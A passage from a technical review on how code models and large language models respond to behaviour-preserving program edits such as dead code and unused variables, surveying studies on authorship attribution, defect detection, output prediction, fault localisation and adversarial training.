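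By this standard, the attribution systems look fragile. When Li, Chen and colleagues limited the tree search to a single edit, it changed 45% of one network's correct attributions on the C++ contest files. With three edits, it changed 88%. For some files, the network may have only narrowly favored the right one of 204 candidates, and the search could pick the most damaging edit for each file. Even so, a system that changes its answer this often after one small edit is hard to trust.

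The same researchers then trained the networks on programs rewritten in other people's styles but labelled with their real authors, and also changed the training procedure. This encourages a network to rely on evidence that is hard to forge. On the C++ contest files, the hiding attack's success rate fell from 95% to 15% for one network and from 95% to 35% for the other. The first network's accuracy on unedited files rose from 88% to 92%, but the second's fell from 85% to 68%. Apparently some models can find other evidence of authorship, while others lose much of the evidence they relied on.

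### Unused variables as symptoms of bugs

Defect detection seems to be a safer task for metamorphic testing, because a bug is a matter of what the program does. But many bugs are mismatches between what a program does and what its author intended, and an unused variable can be the only trace of that intention. Consider this C function:

```c
int save(const char *path) {
    int err = 0;
    if (write_file(path) < 0)
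        err = -1;
    return 0;
}
```

Nothing reads `err`. The programmer almost certainly meant to end with `return err;`, so that the caller would know if the file had not been written. If an experimenter removes the unused variable and tidies up the condition that is now empty, the function becomes:

```c
int save(const char *path) {
    write_file(path);
    return 0;
}
```

The two versions behave identically, and both report success when writing fails. The first looks like a mistake, but the second could be a deliberate decision to ignore failures. A detector that classifies only the first as defective has responded to a real loss of evidence, and a human reviewer might well make the same distinction.

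In *Using Redundancies to Find Errors*, Xie and Engler found this kind of bug in a Linux networking function, which stored an error code when a signal interrupted it but then always returned 0. Their tool for finding assignments that nothing reads led them to 129 errors in one version of Linux, and 26 of the reports they inspected were false alarms. Linux files with redundant code were also 45% to 100% more likely than a random file to contain other serious errors, such as the use of an invalid pointer. So unused code can be a sign that the programmer was careless or confused, even where the code itself is harmless.

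More recent work has found the same connection. In *Effective Bug Detection with Unused Definitions* (2024), Zhong, Xiang and colleagues built a tool that looks for values the program never uses, especially where one developer wrote the value and another ignored or overwrote it. It helped them find 210 previously unknown bugs in four large projects, including Linux and the database MySQL, and developers confirmed 154 of them. In one case, a file server fetched the first item in a list of file attributes and overwrote it before using it. The server could therefore fail to copy information such as a file's owner, which is a security problem. Flix's *Redundancies as Compile-Time Errors* describes a compiler bug with a similar cause, in which the code stored a transformed expression in a variable and then used the untransformed one by mistake.

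Zhong and colleagues estimate that only a small proportion of unused values indicate real bugs. They sampled 60 unused values that developers had removed from the four projects between 2019 and 2021, and found that 42 of the removals (70%) were part of a bug fix, but the sample excludes unused values that developers left in place. IfSQ's *Unreferenced variables strong indicator for other errors* reports that, in a 1986 study by Card, Church and Agresti, 46% of routines without unused variables were free of errors, compared with 17% to 29% of those with at least one.

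The objection is weaker for bugs that people can recognise without knowing what the programmer intended. If a function writes past the end of an array, it is unsafe whatever the programmer had in mind, and deleting an unrelated unused variable doesn't make it safer. Researchers could therefore get a fairer test by separating these bugs from those that depend on intention.

### Edits that change what the program does

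So far, the edits have left behaviour alone and changed only the evidence. Some edits that look just as harmless change the behaviour too. The following C function returns a new number each time the program calls it:

```c
int next_id(void) {
    static int c = 0;
    c = c + 1;
    return c;
}
```

Suppose a C function declares `static int c = 0;`, then increments `c` and returns it. Because `c` is static, it is set to 0 only once, at the start of the program, and keeps its value between calls, so the first three calls return 1, 2 and 3. If an experimenter splits the declaration into `static int c; c = 0;`, the assignment runs on every call, and all three calls return 1.

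Removal can go wrong as well. In C++, a variable that nothing reads may do important work simply by existing:

```cpp
void deposit(int amount) {
    std::lock_guard<std::mutex> guard(m);
    balance += amount;
}
```

Creating `guard` locks `m`, so only one thread can run this code at a time, and C++ releases the lock when the function ends. Without that line, two threads can both read a balance of 100, add 10 each, and both write back 110, losing one deposit. The line is therefore not dead code, even though the variable is unused. A detector that changes its answer from "safe" to "defective" after the line is removed is right, but a metamorphic test would count that answer as a failure.

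Deleting an unused variable can change a program's behavior if computing its value has side effects. In `int n = read_next();`, for example, the call may move the program on to the next item in a file even if nothing reads `n`. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020), which uses program edits in training, therefore limits dead-code elimination to unused code without side effects. Liveness analysis alone does not guarantee this, because it determines whether the stored value is needed, not whether computing it has side effects.

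Inserted code can cause trouble even if it never runs. This Python program would print 5 without the `if` statement:

```python
x = 5

def show():
    if False:
        x = 0
    print(x)

show()
```

With the `if` statement, `show` stops with an error. Python decides which variables are local to a function before running it, and an assignment anywhere in the function makes the variable local, even if that assignment can never run. The last line of `show` therefore refers to a local `x` that has no value, not to the global `x`. Using a name that appears nowhere else in the program avoids the problem.

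Xie and Engler found a commercial program that read the same memory location into the same variable twice in a row. The location belonged to a hardware device, and each read sent the device a command. Deleting the apparently redundant line, or duplicating a read that appeared only once, could therefore change what the device did.

### How many published edits preserve behaviour

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked how often such problems occur in other researchers' published edits. From 28 publications that edit programs in supposedly harmless ways, they selected four that shared their code and had several edits for C or C++, including the tools from Quiring and colleagues and from Li, Chen and colleagues. They applied the resulting 39 edits to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions labelled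 as vulnerable or not, and inspected up to 20 edited functions for each edit by hand. Of the 39 edits, 23 changed the behaviour of at least one function.

One failure involved moving a variable's declaration into a loop. If two consecutive loops use the variable `i`, moving its declaration into the first leaves `i` undeclared in the second. Of the 28 publications in the review, only the one by Quiring and colleagues lists this edit.

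An edit failed the check if it went wrong on even one function, and it might have worked on most others, so the result does not mean that 59% of edited programs in earlier experiments were faulty. Some of the tools were also designed for complete files, whereas Devign contains isolated functions, some with assembly code that the original researchers had not needed to handle. Quiring and colleagues ran every edited contest program on the contest's test input and found that the output never changed.

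Passing the check also doesn't prove that an edit is safe. An edit that goes wrong on 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing 20 inspections, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. One of the 16 edits that passed replaces the number type `float` with the more precise `double`. In C, after `float x = 0.1;`, the comparison `x == 0.1` is normally false, because `x` holds a less precise version of 0.1. After the edit, the comparison is true, so the program may take a different branch.

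### Whether edited copies help find bugs

Because a detector's answers may vary between edited copies of the same function, Hort and colleagues tested whether a vote over all the answers would be more accurate than a single one. They made the copies with the 16 edits and tested VulBERTa and PLBART, two pretrained transformers that others had already fine-tuned on Devign.

Taking a majority vote that included the edited copies made the detectors less accurate. VulBERTa's accuracy fell from 64.7% on the original test functions to 51.4%, and PLBART's fell from 61.8% to 48.1%. Averaging the models' probabilities or fitting a weight for each edit didn't restore the original accuracy. Since 54% of the functions in Devign are not vulnerable, always answering "not vulnerable" would have been more accurate than the majority vote.

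The experiment also provides something rare, separate results for two declaration edits. The table gives the prediction change rate for these and three others.

| Edit | Functions edited | VulBERTa | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change where local variables are declared or first get a value | 1,639 | 46% | 52% |
| Split or merge declarations of several variables | 1,697 | 46% | 53% |
| Insert code that never runs | 2,732 | 38% | 51% |
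| Insert a comment | 2,732 | 46% | 51% |
| Insert whitespace | 2,732 | 46% | 52% |

Adding whitespace reversed about half of a detector's answers, as many as changing declaration style did in the first two rows, so those rows alone don't show that declaration style matters. VulBERTa labelled about 64% of both the original functions and the copies with extra whitespace as safe. Two unrelated sets of answers with those proportions would disagree in $2 \times 0.64 \times 0.36 \approx 46\%$ of cases, which matches the published rate. The answers on the copies therefore appear unrelated to those on the originals.

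It seems more likely that the experiment matched edited copies with the wrong originals than that a small change in whitespace made VulBERTa lose everything it had learned about a function. A mismatch would also explain the poor accuracy, because answers unrelated to the correct ones would, in these proportions, be right about 51% of the time. The published figures can't show which explanation is right. They are not reliable evidence about declaration style, and they make it hard to know whether edited copies could help a detector.

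### Compiling, testing and proving

Three kinds of check can catch an edit that changes behaviour, and each misses different faults.

| Edit | Does compiling catch it? | Do tests catch it? | What a proof must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a variable into the first of two loops that use it | Yes, unless another variable with the same name is in scope | Only if it compiles and the other variable affects the result | No later code uses the variable |
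| Split `static int c = 0;` | No | Only if a test calls the function more than once | The variable is not static |
| Remove a lock guard | No | Unreliably, since the fault depends on timing | Creating and destroying the variable has no other effect |
| Add `if False: x = 0` in Python | No | Yes, if a test reaches the later read of `x` | The name is new to the function |
| Replace `float` with `double` | No | Only if a test input makes the extra precision matter | No result depends on the precision |

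Researchers mostly rely on tests to check that an edit is neutral. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) defines a safe edit as one that leaves results, errors and outside effects the same on every input, but checks only that a project's existing tests give the same outcomes. *Auto-SPT* (2025) describes comparing outputs on a set of test inputs as a common method. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) screens each type of edit in advance by applying it to contest programs, which are self-contained and have outputs that are easy to compare. This is a sensible way to discard bad edits, but it would probably miss some of the faults above because contest programs rarely use locks or hardware devices.

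A proof could cover every input. No algorithm can decide whether every pair of programs is equivalent, but the experimenter only needs to prove that one type of edit is safe under conditions that a tool can check. For example, inside a C function, `int c = E;` can be split into `int c; c = E;` if `E` is an expression that does not mention `c`. If the program's memory is in state $s$ before this code runs, the original line computes `E` in state $s$ and stores the result in `c`. The split version first creates `c` without a value, which cannot affect `E`, then computes `E` in the same state and stores the same result. The rest of the program therefore starts from the same memory and behaves the same way.

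The argument requires that `c` is an ordinary local variable. It fails for a static variable, because the original declaration sets the value only once. A constant cannot receive a value after its declaration, so splitting one produces a program that does not compile. In C++, a variable may also be an object whose constructor runs code. A tool can exclude all these cases by checking each declaration and splitting only those of plain local numeric variables.

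Removing a variable requires stricter conditions. Nothing may read the variable, computing its value must have no side effects and always finish without an error, and creating or destroying it must have no other effect. A tool can easily confirm these conditions for `int limit = 100;`, but not for a variable set by an unknown function. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how to prove all their edits sound, and Hort and colleagues recommend a shared library of edits that come with proofs. Until such a library exists, an experimenter can remove only variables with constant values, which leaves fewer programs to test but makes a change in the model's answer much easier to interpret.

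## Whether large language models still change their answers

Most of the models in the experiments described so far date from 2021 or earlier and were trained for a single task. Large language models have learned from far more code, and many can work through a program in words before they answer. *ReCode* (2022), by Shiqi Wang and colleagues, was an early test of such models. It edited unfinished Python functions, sometimes by adding dead code, and checked whether the models could still complete them. Models have changed so much since then that the results are mainly of historical interest.

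More recent studies often use output prediction, where an unused variable is never a legitimate clue to the answer.

### Four edits with one combined score

Spiess and colleagues started from CRUXEval, a benchmark for output prediction. It has 800 short Python functions that a language model wrote, each with an input. They applied four edits: swapping the two sides of an operation, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code. In a separate test, they renamed the variables.

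They tested 14 models. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them.

| Model | Original programs | Four edits | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6% | 57.9% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 62.6% | 60.3% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.6% | 43.0% | 40.5% |
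| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.5% | 27.5% | 16.0% |

Eight of the 14 models, all small and with openly available weights, showed no statistically significant change after the four edits. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2, which shared the top score on the original programs, lost 23 points.

Spiess and colleagues report accuracy rather than the prediction change rate, so a small model's individual answers may have changed much more than its accuracy did. The columns also seem to cover slightly different sets of programs. The small models' scores on the originals all match a whole number of correct answers out of 800, while every score in the "four edits" column matches a whole number out of 712. If the missing programs were unusually easy or hard, leaving them out could shift a small model's score by a few points, which may be why Qwen2.5 14B appears to improve. Leaving them out makes almost no difference to the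 three strongest models' scores, because those models got nearly all the originals right.

There is no separate score for dead code. It could have caused most of a model's drop or almost none of it.

### What happened to GPT-5.2

Another experiment in the same study casts doubt on whether the edits caused GPT-5.2's drop. Spiess and colleagues gave 684 of the programs ten new inputs each, without editing the code. They also tried a reworded prompt, written to help models predict when a program would stop with an error. It included instructions to analyse the type and value of every variable and report any error, along with a worked example that ends in an error. None of the inputs in the table below causes an error.

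| Unedited programs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published inputs, original prompt | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| New inputs, original prompt | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Published inputs, reworded prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| New inputs, reworded prompt | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

The reworded prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the published inputs by 23 points, as much as the four edits had. In about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, GPT-5.2 now predicted an error that did not occur. Spiess and colleagues could not explain the other new mistakes.

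GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the published programs with their published inputs and the original prompt, and between 75% and 80% in every other condition. The result that needs explaining may therefore be the 99% rather than the lower scores.

One possible explanation is memorisation. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and a model that had seen its answers in training would do well on the published questions and worse after any change to the program or the input. GPT-5.2's mistakes on the new inputs fit this explanation. It got all ten inputs right for 56% of programs. If it had an independent 79.6% chance of being right on each input, it would have done so for only about 10%, since $0.796^{10} \approx 0.10$. The mistakes were therefore concentrated in particular programs, as if GPT-5.2 could work out some programs and not others. Yet it answered the published question correctly for almost all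 the programs.

Memorisation does not explain as easily why answers change when the prompt is reworded. Rewording leaves the function and the input unchanged, so a model that had memorised the answer should usually still give it. It might not if it had learned the answers together with the exact wording of the published prompt, but nobody has shown that.

The test conditions may also have differed in ways unrelated to the programs. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings, which can determine how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2 could have produced these scores by reasoning at length about the published questions and only briefly about the others. If it reasons less by default than GPT-5 Nano, that could also explain why Nano, a much cheaper model, did better on everything but the originals. The researchers suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version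 of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting, but they did not test this.

Three further checks would help to settle the matter:

- Compare GPT-5.2's wrong answers on the new inputs with the published outputs. A model that was reciting from memory would often give the old output for the new input.
- Run the edited programs with the reworded prompt. If GPT-5.2 again scored about 76%, the edits would have had no effect of their own.
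- Repeat the experiment on newly written functions, which cannot have been in the training data.

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro provide better evidence about the edits. The four edits lowered GPT-5 Nano's score by 9.3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 3.5, about three and four times as much, respectively, as renaming variables did. Neither model did noticeably worse on new inputs or with the reworded prompt, so memorised answers and sensitivity to the prompt are unlikely to explain these drops. Something in the four edits caused strong models to make errors that can't be excused by arguments about helpful clues, though it may not have been the dead code.

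### Inserted code with its own score

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of inserted code separately in *CodeCrash*. They used the 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 output-prediction questions from LiveCodeBench, which are based on people's solutions to programming problems. They first put every program into a standard format so that the original and edited versions would not differ in layout.

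Their tool inserts three kinds of code: global variables with the same names as local ones, branches and loops whose condition is false, and functions that would run forever if anything called them. Applied to a Python version of `countEven`, it might produce this:

```python
count = 24

def count_even(values):
    while False:
        temp1 = values
    def spare():
        i = 1
        while True:
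            i += 1
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v % 2 == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

For the list 2, 4, 5, 8, the function still returns 3. One of the tool's seven false conditions is a call to `print`, which runs and displays something without changing the returned value, so a little of the inserted code is not strictly dead.

The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for 17 models that had to answer at once without showing any working.

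| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Insert code | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| Rename variables and functions | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Rewrite conditions in a roundabout form | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Add misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |

Inserted code lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points across both collections. On CRUXEval, the loss ranged from 3.1 points for the smallest Llama model to 15.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Bigger or newer models did not always lose fewer points. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the predecessor of Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost only 4.6.

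Inserting code did more harm than renaming on CRUXEval, and less on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute this to the function names. Every function in CRUXEval is called `f`, whereas LiveCodeBench has names such as `minimumCost`, from which a model can roughly guess what to expect. Renaming removes this clue, which inserted code leaves in place. Models that had to answer immediately evidently used the function's name to predict the output, even though the name has no effect on what the function returns. This supports the surface-text view, at least for such models.

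The results are less clear for models that reason first. When Lam and colleagues asked the same 17 models to work through each program step by step, they measured only the combined effect of the three edits. The average relative loss of accuracy fell from about 25% to 15%, and GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 5%. They also tested three models trained to reason at length, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The combined edits lowered the accuracy of each by at most 1.8 points.

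The edits still affected the reasoning models, mostly by lengthening their reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 906 tokens of reasoning for an original program and 1,618 for an edited one, while its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Some of the extra text is unavoidable because the edited programs are longer and there is more to check. Measuring only the final answer misses this increase, which could matter to anyone paying by the token.

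It is unclear why these reasoning models lost so little when GPT-5 Nano, a later reasoning model, lost 9 points on edited CRUXEval programs. The two studies used different edits and prompts, and nobody has run both sets of edits on the same model.

Later figures tend to combine inserted code with other changes. The abstract of the published version of *CodeCrash* gives an average drop of 23.2%, but this is a relative loss, and misleading comments, messages and hints make up half of the weight in the average. *TREAT* (2025), a broader set of tests for code models, uses only the version that combines all three structural edits. Other researchers have tried to make the inserted code look more natural. For example, *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a language model writes one to four inert lines to fit the surrounding code.

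### Finding the same fault twice

The largest losses come from a different task, finding the faulty line in a program. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on this task in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. The study first appeared as *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, and the results below come from its latest version.

The researchers collected 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with at least 50 lines and a description of what it should do. The experiment had four steps:

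1. Insert a simple fault into a program, such as a loop that runs once too often or a plus sign in place of a minus.
2. Give a model the faulty program and the description, and ask for the number of the faulty line.
3. If the model is right, edit the program without changing its behaviour or the fault.
4. Ask the same model again, with no record of its earlier answer.

The model under test wrote the dead code and the misleading comments and variable names. A program then placed these in the code and tracked where the faulty line moved. None of the edits were chosen by search.

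Across all the edits, the models failed to find 78% of the faults that they had found before. The results for three kinds of edit are separate:

| Edit | Faults found again |
|---|---|
| Insert dead code | 20.4% |
| Add misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Use misleading variable names | 29.0% |

Dead code hurt performance the most of the three. In one example, a car simulation has a fault in the line that updates the car's vertical position. When an unreachable block defining a function for logging sensor values was added, the model identified a line inside that block as the fault, which can't be right because code that never runs can't produce wrong output.

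The difference between dead code and misleading names may instead come from the fault's position in the program. Inserted code can push the fault further down, whereas renaming a variable doesn't move any lines. The models were much worse at finding faults late in a program. Of the faults they located, 56% were in the first quarter of the lines and only 6% in the last quarter. The model also has to give the exact line number, so it could recognise the faulty statement but miscount the lines. A fair control would insert the same number of blank lines or neutral comments.

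The ten models include GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2025. Haroon, Spiess, Lam and their colleagues did not test any model released in 2026, any coding agent, or any model used to grade code. An agent can usually run a program, so it seldom needs to predict the output by reading the code. It does need to decide which line to change, so fault localisation is closer to an agent's work than output prediction is. But an agent could also run tests to check its guess, which these models could not do.

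### Why the unedited program needs a second run

A loss of almost 80% is hard to reconcile with the single-digit losses in output prediction. Part of the difference may come from random variation in the models' answers. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so it may answer the same question differently when asked twice. An experiment that tests a model once on the original program and once on the edited program will count some of this variation as an effect of the edit.

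The problem is worse when the experimenter keeps only the programs that the model got right the first time. Suppose that a model has a chance $p$ of answering correctly on a given program, and that $p$ differs from program to program. Among the programs it gets right on one run, the share that it gets right again on a second run, with no edit at all, is

$$P(\text{right again} \mid \text{right once}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

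where $E$ stands for the average over all programs. The numerator is the share of programs that the model gets right on both runs, and the denominator is the share it gets right on the first.

Here are three invented models, each of which is right 40% of the time:

| Chance of a right answer | Right again without any edit | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on two-fifths of programs, 0% on the rest | 100% | 0% |
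| 70% on half the programs, 10% on the other half | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 40% on every program | 40% | 60% |

Without the second run, an experimenter might report that an edit turned 60% of the third model's correct answers into wrong ones, even though the edit had no effect.

Haroon and colleagues do not report rerunning the models on the unedited programs, and a model could easily find some faults by luck. On those programs, GPT-4o found between 17% and 33% of the faults, depending on the language and the kind of fault, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet found between 32% and 83%. These rates exclude faults that none of the ten models could find.

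Their results for different numbers of edits give a rough idea of how much this could matter. The test included only faults that the models had already found once. In Python, the models found 42.9% of these faults again when the researchers had applied an edit once, and 29.3% when they had applied it eight times. Each further application lowered the share by about 1.9 points on average. If the same trend held from zero edits, the models would have found only about 45% of the faults again in unedited code. The same calculation gives about 17% for Java.

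The edits could still account for most of the loss, because the first edit may do far more damage than the later ones, for instance by moving the fault or by making a familiar program look strange. A second run on the unedited programs would distinguish this from random variation. Without that run, the 78% is an upper limit on the edits' effect. The ranking of the edits is more reliable, because random variation should affect the results for dead code, comments and names about equally.

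The output-prediction results do not have this problem, because they compare average accuracy over all the programs, including those that a model first got wrong. Lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. For a model that is right 88% of the time on 712 programs, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain GPT-5 Nano's loss of 9 points.

Lam and colleagues provide a baseline for how often repeating a question changes whether the answer is right. They collected three answers to every question from the models that answered at once. In 95.8% of cases, the three answers were all right or all wrong. In the other 4.2%, one answer differed from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs disagreed. A single repeat would therefore have changed whether the answer was right in about 2.8% of cases ($4.2\% \times 2/3$).

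That figure applies only to those models and settings. The researchers used a temperature of 0.2, which makes a model choose its most probable token much more often than it would by default. They also counted two different wrong answers as agreement, so the prediction change rate between repeated runs would be higher. Other models vary more. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) found substantial differences between runs of o4-mini under identical settings. Users cannot set o4-mini's temperature.

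Setting the temperature to zero, where that is possible, removes most of the variation between runs, but experiments still need a control. In the `countEven` example, a small change reversed a close decision between two names even though code2vec's calculation involved no randomness. A language model at temperature zero also settles close decisions the same way each time, so repeated runs will look stable even if a change as small as an extra space might reverse the result. A careful experiment therefore needs both the neutral comment described earlier and a second run of the unedited program.

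### Asking about dead code outright

In all of these tests, researchers infer from a model's answers whether dead code misled it. Chen and colleagues instead asked models directly whether contest programs in Python and Java contained dead code. Some programs had unused code that the original programmers had left behind, and some had unreachable code that the researchers had inserted. Each model had to classify a program as normal or as containing one of these two kinds.

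| Model | F1, unused code | F1, unreachable code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 64 |
| GPT-4o with three worked examples | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned system | 94 | 97 |

GPT-4o recognised 83% of the programs with unreachable code but only 47% of those with unused code. A false condition is visible in one place, whereas confirming that a variable is unused means checking the rest of the program. Ordinary programming tools, by contrast, detect unused variables easily but missed most of the inserted unreachable code. GPT-4o also reported dead code in 29% of the normal programs.

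The fine-tuned system pairs a small CodeBERT classifier with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The classifier alone scored almost as well as the whole system, so a small model can learn to recognise unreachable code from thousands of labelled examples. The training and test programs came from the same collection, but the test used patterns of unreachable code that were absent from training.

GPT-4o's low scores are partly due to the test itself. Automatic tools labeled the unused code, and Chen and colleagues assumed these tools were always right. The labels also cover unused functions and imports, not only variables. On a simpler set of Go programs, GPT-4o scored 68 and 82. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its scores, which also suggests that they depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

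Recognising dead code and answering correctly despite it are separate abilities, and a model may have one without the other. A model can correctly predict what `countEven` returns by going through the lines in order, setting `limit` to 100 and never using it again, without noticing that the variable is unused. A model might also identify dead code when asked and still be influenced by a name in it when answering another question. To find out how often either happens, researchers would have to ask the same model both kinds of question about the same programs.

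Equivalence judgements, in which the model decides whether two programs always give the same output, come closer to the metamorphic test. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) introduced SeqCoBench, a benchmark that pairs short Python programs with edited copies. Only some of the edits preserve behaviour. *EquiBench* (2025) contains a wider range of pairs, from programs with renamed variables to independent solutions of the same problem.

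Sun and colleagues tested nine models on samples from SeqCoBench and EquiBench. The best, o4-mini, was right on 97% of the SeqCoBench pairs, 91% of the EquiBench pairs with renamed variables, and 82% of the EquiBench pairs written by different people. The SeqCoBench result is fairly good evidence that a model can tell harmless edits from harmful ones in programs of about eight lines. The two programs in a pair look very similar whether or not they are equivalent, so a model could not get such a score just by calling similar programs equivalent. But the sample mixes many kinds of edit, and Sun and colleagues left out EquiBench's dead-code elimination pairs, so there is no separate result for trivial edits.

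They also found that some models hardly compare the programs. Mistral 7B answered "equivalent" every time on pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, and at least 97% of the time on pairs in which one solution was wrong. Such a model would look almost perfect on a test made up entirely of semantics-preserving edits, so the test also needs edits that change behaviour.

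## Whether training on edited programs removes the weakness

If an unused variable makes a model change its answers, an obvious remedy is to add programs with unused variables to its training data. After this training, the same edit often changes fewer answers. But the model may have learned either to base its answers on what a program does, or only to skip lines like `String label = "done";` while still relying on other features of the text.

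Training on edited programs should remove the weakness if the model fails only because those programs are unfamiliar. But if the model relies on surface text, training may only shift that reliance to other text, and an attacker would then switch to an edit that the defender left out. Testing the model on an edit it has never seen is more informative than testing it on one it trained on, where it should improve in either case. A model that relies on what the program does should ignore the unseen edit too.

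### Training against the worst edit

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has edited each program in the most damaging way available:

$$\min_{w} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{q \in Q^k} L(w, q(x), y) \Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a program, $y$ for the correct answer and $L$ for the loss. The set $Q^k$ contains every sequence of $k$ edits that the attacker may apply, and $q(x)$ is the program after one such sequence $q$. The attacker chooses $q$ to maximize the loss, and the defender chooses $w$ to minimize the loss that results.

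Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, applied this to method naming in Java and Python. Their attacker could choose from eight edits, including renaming a variable, adding a print statement and wrapping the method in code that catches errors. The dead-code edit adds this line at the start or end of the method:

```java
if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }
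```

The attacker then replaces `HOLE` with a variable name, either at random or by following the gradient, much as DAMP does.

Finding the sequence of edits that raises the loss most would take far too long, because eight edits can form $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of five, before counting the choice of names. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained against single edits only. They prepared the edited programs in advance with holes for the names, which they filled periodically during training. For each batch, they used whichever edit raised the loss of the whole batch most. They gave unedited programs 40% of the weight in the loss so that the model would still do well on ordinary code.

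Before this training, the dead-code edit lowered the F1 score of a sequence-to-sequence network on one Java collection by 4.0 points with a random name and by 7.7 points with a name chosen by search. Code2seq's score fell by 1.4 and 2.9 points, respectively. The table gives results for two other collections, where the attacker could use any one of the eight edits with a name chosen by search.

| Model and language | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
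|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, Java | 32.3 | 17.2 | 37.8 | 32.8 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, Python | 28.9 | 16.2 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Code2seq, Java | 39.2 | 19.6 | 40.6 | 27.5 |
| Code2seq, Python | 37.4 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

Across all four collections in the study, adversarial training raised the sequence-to-sequence network's score under attack by about 14 points and code2seq's by about 6. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that code2seq gained less because one edit can alter many syntax-tree paths.

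Some of the sequence-to-sequence network's gain came from general improvement rather than robustness. Its score on unedited Java methods also rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because the edited copies gave it more varied data. Training on the same edits with random names gave a score of 30.1 under attack in Java, not far below the 32.8 from searching for damaging names.

Training against one edit at a time also helped against attacks that combined five. On the Java methods, a five-edit attack cut the normally trained network's score to 9.8, while the adversarially trained network still scored 29.7. The attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible edit sequences for each program, but trying 50 lowered the adversarially trained network's score only slightly, to 27.4.

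However, all five edits came from the same set of eight. A network that learned to skip any block beginning with `if (false)` would do well on this test without learning anything about unused variables, let alone program behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not reserve an edit for testing, and they published no separate result for dead code after training.

### Pulling equivalent programs together

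Contrastive training works on the vector that a model computes for a program, before the model learns any particular task. The ContraCode method, from *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, takes two edited versions of the same program and trains the model to give them similar vectors. At the same time, it pushes away the vectors of other programs. If $e$ is the vector of one version, $e^+$ that of its equivalent partner, and each $e^-$ that of an unrelated program, the loss is

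$$-\log \frac{\exp(e \cdot e^+ / t)}{\exp(e \cdot e^+ / t) + \sum_{e^-} \exp(e \cdot e^- / t)}$$

where $t$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability that the model would pick out the right partner from the crowd. The unrelated programs are essential, because without them the model could reach a perfect result by giving every program the same vector.

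The researchers used 1.8 million JavaScript functions, and each comparison included more than 100,000 unrelated programs. They used compiler tools to produce the equivalent versions with 11 kinds of edit, including inserting and removing dead code. One of the 11, deleting random lines, can change what a program does.

They then tested clone detection on 274 human-written solutions to 33 problems. The scores below give the chance that the model rates a pair of solutions to the same problem as more similar than a pair of solutions to different problems. Guessing would score 50%. In the last two columns, an attacker creates 4 or 16 edited versions of one program in each pair and keeps the most damaging one.

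| Training before the test | Unedited | Worst of 4 | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 72.3% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| Filling in hidden tokens | 74.0% | 25.8% | 4.5% |
| ContraCode | 75.7% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 79.4% | 37.8% | 10.1% |

Scores can fall far below 50% because the attacker makes matching pairs look different and non-matching pairs look alike. ContraCode prevented most of this drop. Adding the common training task of predicting hidden tokens gave the best score on unedited programs but removed most of the protection, so a model can improve on ordinary code while becoming much easier to fool. On unedited programs, ContraCode scored only 3.4 points higher than a network with random weights, which suggests that much of this test depends on simple textual similarity.

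The attacker's edits again came from the set used in training. They included removing dead code but not inserting it, so the result is evidence about removal combined with renaming and reformatting.

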